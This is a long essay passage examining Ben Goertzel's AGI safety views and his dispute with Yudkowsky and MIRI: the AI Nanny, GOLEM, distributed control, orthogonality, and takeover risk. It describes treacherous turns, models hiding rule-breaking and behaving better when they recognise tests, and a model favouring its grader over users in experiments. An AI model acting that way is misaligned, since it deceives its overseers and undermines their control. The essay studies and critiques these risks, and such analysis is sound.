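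Openness also arms bad actors, a risk Goertzel had already named in 2010. He now suggests that an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the global network might be enough for a group to design a pathogen, release it and wait in a bunker. Defenders can't recall a virus the way they can patch software. He replies that secrecy isn't robust protection either, because rivals can spy or reverse engineer. That may be so, but a delay of even a few years could be valuable if people used it to improve vaccines and detection.

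His technical remedy is in Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. A reasoning system constantly has to choose which step to take next, and he thinks that learning to choose well across many fields is the most valuable thing the network would have. He would split this skill into encrypted pieces on many machines. Together they would compute the next step without any one of them ever holding the whole. If *θ* is the level of capability at which a stolen copy becomes dangerous, the aim is

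*what a thief can extract < θ < what the whole network can do.*

Goertzel acknowledges that a thief could train an imitation by watching the network's answers, or create enough fake identities to outvote the honest participants. He also concedes that the protection would be weak at first, before the network had learned much, and that it wouldn't stop authorised users who ask for something terrible. The pathogen example adds another difficulty. If a fairly weak AGI is enough, then *θ* is low and the thief doesn't need to extract much.

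The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a free mind child. Goertzel wants the most dangerous kinds of task to require approval from a broad group of participants, with human review. An AGI running on this network would therefore need permission to pursue some lines of thought. He may see the network as part of the AGI's own mind, but the human reviewers would still be exercising control, and with good reason.

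*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen? (2026)* points out that some risks call for restricting access to powerful AI, while the danger of concentrated power calls for spreading it. Goertzel is persuasive about concentrated power, but he has much less to offer on risks that call for restriction, such as engineered pathogens.

### Big Brother, the Nanny and GOLEM

Goertzel has proposed AI involving far more control than his usual view would suggest several times. In 2004 he compared two futures. An "AI Buddha" would follow joy, growth and choice, and rewrite itself until it was vastly superintelligent. An "AI Big Brother" would keep the human world stable and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology.

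Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha, though he thought it riskier than Big Brother. He acknowledged that Big Brother would go through masses of surveillance data, might scan brains for plans to build a self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. It could also free people from want and let them live in small city-states of their choice. He planned to experiment with simpler AI first. If self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous, he would build Big Brother and move very slowly.

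By 2011 he had warmed to the second option. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposes an AGI as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he calls mildly superhuman, with access to worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. Its built-in goals would include these:

- do not change its own goals
- do not raise its own intelligence quickly
- hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
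- help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
- listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

He reasons that technology will keep advancing, that it lets smaller groups do greater damage, and that humans are losing the ability to keep watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI likely to bring about a good Singularity, the period of runaway technological change he expects. The Nanny would be temporary because he considers permanent limits on technology undesirable. He says a large part of his personality rebels against the idea, but he defends it as he would defend government, as something offensive that human nature makes necessary.

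In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel develops the proposal in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that humanity or its AIs might lose the motivation to create superintelligence. Goertzel also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Their objection has merit, because the Nanny has to predict what a strong majority would oppose, and one that misunderstood "prevent" or "threaten" would have an army of robots to act on its mistake. Goertzel concedes that stating the Nanny's goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution. But he fairly replies that goals should be easier to keep stable in a mind that hardly changes than in one that keeps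 rewriting itself.

The ethical argument is harder to reconcile with his Nanny proposal. He says the Nanny would be a richer mind than ours, yet he would lock its goals for up to two centuries and then have it surrender its power. If the danger is great enough to justify this, then controlling an AGI is sometimes acceptable, and he and his critics disagree partly about how great the danger is.

*GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a design that wraps around another AGI and may let it improve radically while keeping its initial goals. The design relies on a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities, so that the system can assess whether a change to itself would serve those goals. Goertzel calls his argument for the design informal, and hopes for a system that is "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Keeping the initial goals fixed is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than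 to Goertzel's idea of a child that outgrows its parents' plans.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, allows for both. An AGI could aim to keep its goals stable, or to let them change at a controlled pace. Part of the mathematics is the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose that each round of self-modification brings any two possible goal systems closer together, to at most *k* times their previous distance, where *k* is less than 1. Then repeated rounds lead to goals that no longer change, and the total drift from the starting goals is at most

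*(size of the first change) / (1 − k).*

If the first change has size 0.01 and *k* is 0.9, the goals can never drift further than 0.1. When *k* is very close to 1, the bound allows almost any drift. A small bound would be reassuring if we knew that an AGI met the condition, and if the measure of distance captured what people care about. A small change in a formula could greatly change how an AGI treats us.

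Across these proposals Goertzel is fairly consistent in disliking permanent control by humans. He has been willing to consider nearly every other kind.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI systems began asking for slower development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI's exponential growth a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reports that the heads of rival companies supported Amodei.

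Goertzel responded within days in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He grants that the risks are real and that the industry is proceeding without adequate care, but he thinks sincere worry has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He attributes this to human self-deception. In his account, people evolved both selfish and group-minded drives, which became harder to reconcile in large societies, and they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they reconcile them. He thinks evil happens to people and institutions when they lose their balance, and he admits that it has happened to him.

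Even if this is good psychology, a person with mixed motives can still be right about the danger. Goertzel has his own AGI project, so the same suspicion applies to him. His better objection is in the earlier post, where he doubts that rival countries could verify a pause in time and points out that poorer countries would give up economic gains. He once considered a 200-year delay himself, but he trusted a superhuman Nanny to enforce it, and he doesn't trust governments or companies to do so. Until AGIs outgrow human command, he would rather rely on a collective with constitutional limits, in which no single company, government or AI rules.

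At least one laboratory has described something like autonomy in stages. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even where Claude disagrees. This resembles the upbringing Goertzel describes, except that Anthropic decides how far trust has grown and does not commit to ever giving Claude full autonomy. The constitution sets no date or test for the next stage, and Goertzel's plans for lifting the cap on a young AGI's intelligence also lack these.

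## Would such an AGI spare humanity? The dispute with MIRI

Giving an AGI its freedom makes sense only if people can expect to survive it. Goertzel and Yudkowsky have disagreed about whether they would since at least 2000, when Yudkowsky visited Webmind in New York and tried to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create an AGI himself.

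### The Scary Idea in four premises

By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling Goertzel on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought it would kill everybody if it succeeded. He looked for a clear written argument for this view, found none, and reconstructed one in the post that IEET ran.

| Premise | Goertzel's view in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though he is not convinced |
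| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them | Doubtful, since he thinks human value is fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human |
| A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly would very probably end badly for humans | He has no strong sense of the odds and expects experiments to clarify them |

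Goertzel agrees that the argument makes sense if you accept its premises. He objects that the institute's supporters keep going from "this could happen" to "this will almost certainly happen". The objection is fair, but his own answers don't make the danger small. Suppose someone thinks a hard takeoff is 50% likely and that, if one happens, a bad outcome is also 50% likely. The risk by that route alone is 0.5 × 0.5, or one in four. Few people would accept that risk, even though it is less than "almost certain", and nothing Goertzel says about the last two premises rules it out.

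Goertzel replies that delay also has victims, since people die every day whom an AGI might have saved. He jokes that anyone who holds back beneficial AGI out of speculative fear is "killing my grandma". He also worries more about nasty people using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs.

Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rest on today's physics, which may be wrong, and would need a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has. He also suspects that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware will be somewhat unpredictable. He would rather build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics along with their thinking, and let humanity decide what to do next when it knows more, with a pause as one of the options.

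Goertzel's plan depends on the early systems staying at an early stage while people study them. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky argues that an AGI need not learn at human speed, and that nothing guarantees events will move slowly enough for us to react. If he is right, the experiments might end before people had learned enough from them. But developers can still be cautious without a formal proof. One reader of Goertzel's post remarked that there are many options between waiting for such a proof and hoping for the best.

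### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky defends the premise about fragility in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 post, by describing minds in which one missing value ruins almost everything. The first has almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what causes them, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

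He doesn't expect an AI to develop boredom on its own. Exploring is useful up to a point, so most minds that simply maximise something would explore for a while, then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it.

Some people answer that they would be happy to leave the future to strange minds with strange goals. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of beings he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a future will happen only if something powerful enough to create it wants it. In the future he describes, sentient beings have enjoyable, varied experiences, and they learn, discover and choose freely.

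That is very close to joy, growth and choice. Growth would rule out the endless replay, and joy would rule out the universe without experiences. The two men seem to disagree less about what a good future contains than about how to reach it. Yudkowsky thinks an AGI must inherit human values in detail, while Goertzel suspects that many kinds of mind would arrive at principles like his without doing so.

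Goertzel argues that human value is robust, citing how much it has changed over history and how many forms it already takes. But all of that change happened among humans, nearly all of whom get bored and feel some sympathy for others. This history shows that our values can survive a change of culture, but it is much weaker evidence that they would survive in a different kind of mind.

### Would an AGI gain by keeping people alive?

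In the 2010 post, Goertzel wonders whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage an AGI from squashing other sentient beings, but he is no surer of this than of its opposite. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum closely associated with Yudkowsky, argued much more confidently that very high intelligence requires empathy, because a mind that destroys its potential partners gives up the gains from working with them, perhaps forever. When someone else asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, he said he had none because he couldn't cooperate with one.

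Another commenter invoked comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AGI might be better than people at both designing chips and growing food, yet still do best by designing chips and buying its food from them.

The replies identified a gap in this argument. If trading with humans is worth 5 units to the AGI and ignoring them is worth nothing, it does better to trade. But if it could turn the humans' land, factories and bodies into something worth 50 units, it would gain more by doing that than by trading. Countries and companies rarely have that option, so economists can usually ignore it. A superintelligence might have it, and then only its values would protect us.

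Commenters also argued that untested programs nearly always have bugs, so an untested AGI would probably have some in whatever part was supposed to stop it from killing everyone. One optimist suggested that the AGI could fix its own bugs. It could fix many of them, but if its goals had a bug, it would use those faulty goals to decide whether anything needed fixing.

### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

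In early 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, debated Goertzel in writing. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, begin with what they seem to agree on:

- Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology could prevent it.
- Humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
- Humanity is on a risky course and is unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.
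- AGI is likely this century.
- AGI will transform the world. It might destroy us or be the best thing that ever happens to us.
- A good outcome will take careful effort.

Goertzel recalls a class at Rutgers University in 2010, where Anna Salamon of the institute told his students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She replied that the risk was still not zero and the stakes were high. He says he had much the same conversation with several others, including Yudkowsky.

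Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it.

Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, attempted such an argument later that month. In his draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), he calls Goertzel's complaint valid and, instead of a random mind, considers the kind of AGI Goertzel wants, with friendly-looking goals, a roughly human-like design and a caring upbringing. He argues that people define its goals with everyday concepts, which nobody can define fully. An AGI without human instincts would probably learn these concepts slightly wrong, and a powerful AGI might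 exploit the difference. Even a different concept of time could be fatal. The AGI's teachers might never notice such errors, because they couldn't read its concepts directly.

One reader asked why a highly intelligent system with the goal "make people happy" wouldn't work out what we meant by it. Sotala replied that an AGI doesn't read its goals as instructions and ask what the author meant, just as we want to eat when we get hungry without first working out why hunger evolved. The reader countered with the example of Google Maps, which doesn't misunderstand a request to find McDonald's.

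Today's language models undermine part of Sotala's argument, because they handle ordinary human concepts well, including vague moral ones, despite learning them from text rather than from a human childhood. His reply about hunger has held up better, because a system can understand exactly what people want without sharing their goals.

### Orthogonality in theory and in practice

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel argue about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel says this may be true but questions why it matters what is possible in principle. He proposes instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have.

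Goertzel's example is a superintelligence that wants to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thinks that goal is too stupid for such a mind to keep. When Muehlhauser asks what "stupid" means here, Goertzel roughly defines it to mean that a highly intelligent system that interacted freely with the universe and could revise its goals would be very unlikely to end up with this one.

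But an AI whose goal is to make Mickey Mouse shapes would have a reason to refuse to revise that goal, because it would expect the change to result in fewer of them. Goertzel's best answer is that no real mind runs entirely on explicit goals, because pursuing them takes too much computation. Other processes would also be at work, and they might gradually pull the AI away from its original goal. That could well happen, but it gives us no reason to think the AI would drift towards anything we would like.

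Goertzel also doubts that a superintelligence would care only about calculating the digits of pi, because the task is too simple to need one. A reader pointed out that clever people have happily spent years on pi, inventing new algorithms and building supercomputers to calculate it. Another commenter on the same dialogue thought that MIRI didn't need the orthogonality thesis, because if nobody knows which goals go with enormous power over the world, nobody should assume that intelligence alone will lead an AGI towards what we value.

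At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel says he has a strong intuition that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but acknowledges that he can rationally defend only the claim that it *might*. He adds that people usually need much less evidence to try something than to stop others from trying it. That standard is reasonable when the people taking the risk are the ones who would suffer, but if an AGI project went as badly as the institute fears, everyone else would suffer too.

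### Minds that outgrow their goals

In 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom among the thinkers who didn't accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom then published *Superintelligence* (2014), and Goertzel read it as a more careful version of the same idea. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review article that borrows the book's title, sums up the position of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in six claims:

1. Superintelligence is very probably possible.
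2. Machines that improve themselves are a likely route to it.
3. Humans will usually find it very hard to predict what such a machine becomes.
4. An AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably stop pursuing them.
5. It will most likely end up with goals that have little to do with human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race.

Goertzel tends to accept the first four, partly accepts the fifth, and mostly rejects the sixth. Accepting that friendly goals will probably not last is a large concession, because he wants to start an AGI off with such goals. A good upbringing therefore can't be his whole answer. He must also think that a superintelligence that no longer shares our values would probably leave us alone. He suggests that it might move somewhere we can't detect, but admits that we can't know what it would do, any more than ants can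 predict what human settlers will do to their nests.

Goertzel finds some reassurance in "open-ended intelligence", an idea from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact and become better coordinated, with no goal fixed in advance. They see this process in evolution, the growth of a brain and beehives. Goertzel adds the example of a child, who develops fundamentally different interests as well as getting better at pursuing existing aims.

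Bostrom warns that an AI told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thinks this is mainly a problem for "reward-maximisers", systems built to push a score as high as possible. He thinks an AI that absorbed human values by living with people would be less likely to make that mistake, though it could still learn the wrong lessons. Bostrom also fears a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel suggests studying AIs below human level to see when this occurs and whether a good relationship with their makers prevents it.

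A mind open-ended enough to outgrow an obsession with paperclips can also outgrow kindness, a risk Goertzel says little about. He even argues that if superintelligences competed for power, the winners would be those that freely created successors very different from themselves. An AGI that insisted on successors who cared about humans would then be at a disadvantage. Goertzel doubts there will be such a simple contest, and his optimism depends quite heavily on that doubt.

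### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a better argument than the one about a mind chosen at random. They explain that companies grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. Nobody chooses what the AI comes to want, and it may want something that merely went together with a good score in training. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sweet food and invent sweeteners without calories. They conclude that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt.

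In his reply a month later, Goertzel returns to the random mind, saying that the mind children people make will come from a "very biased distribution". This defeats the old argument, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to make a friendly mind likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible mind in a trillion would be friendly, and that good design and upbringing made a friendly one a billion times more likely. The chance would still be only about one in a thousand, though with a stronger bias it could be nearly certain. The book is about how strong the bias is with current training methods, so pointing out that a bias exists doesn't answer it.

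Goertzel could also argue that a working Hyperon might fall outside Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. He doesn't expect language models to become AGI, and Hyperon is meant to work quite differently from them. As a reader commented under his essay, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to systems made with "anything remotely like current technologies", and Goertzel is wrong to say that they treat beneficial AGI as impossible. Goertzel would still have to show that Hyperon's goals came out as intended.

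He now accepts orthogonality "in theory" but says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He argues that mammals are generally more intelligent and emotionally warmer than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than other mammals do.

But mammals also feed their young with milk, and many live in groups, so evolution favoured caring for others for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary, and they are not known for compassion. Human intelligence has also done little for the animals on factory farms. An AGI would have no infants to feed and no group to belong to unless its makers supplied some substitute. Goertzel's teaching programme, which had its critics, was meant to address this lack.

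### Evidence from trained models

Goertzel also points out that training can already influence how language models behave, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values. Recent experiments partly support him.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught two OpenAI models a short set of written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested the models for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This large drop came from explaining principles in words, one of the methods Goertzel and Pitt recommend.

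The models also often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when the models recognise a test.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test of whether a model is trying to help its users or to get a high score. The two aims usually lead to the same answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another, then recorded which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured.

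Yudkowsky and Soares would predict this result, since the training seems to have produced an unintended desire to satisfy the grader. But it comes from one run of one model, and that run omitted safety training, which the 2025 experiment suggests can make a large difference. Goertzel can also cite the result in his favor, since he has complained for years about systems built around narrow rewards, and this one learned to pursue them.

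Goertzel can't put all the blame on other people's methods. The young AGI that he and Pitt describe starts out wanting its teacher's approval, and a teacher who rewards good behaviour is a kind of grader. Goertzel expects a richer mind, with many goals and a shared life with people, to outgrow that early wish to please, but nobody has yet built such a mind to test this.
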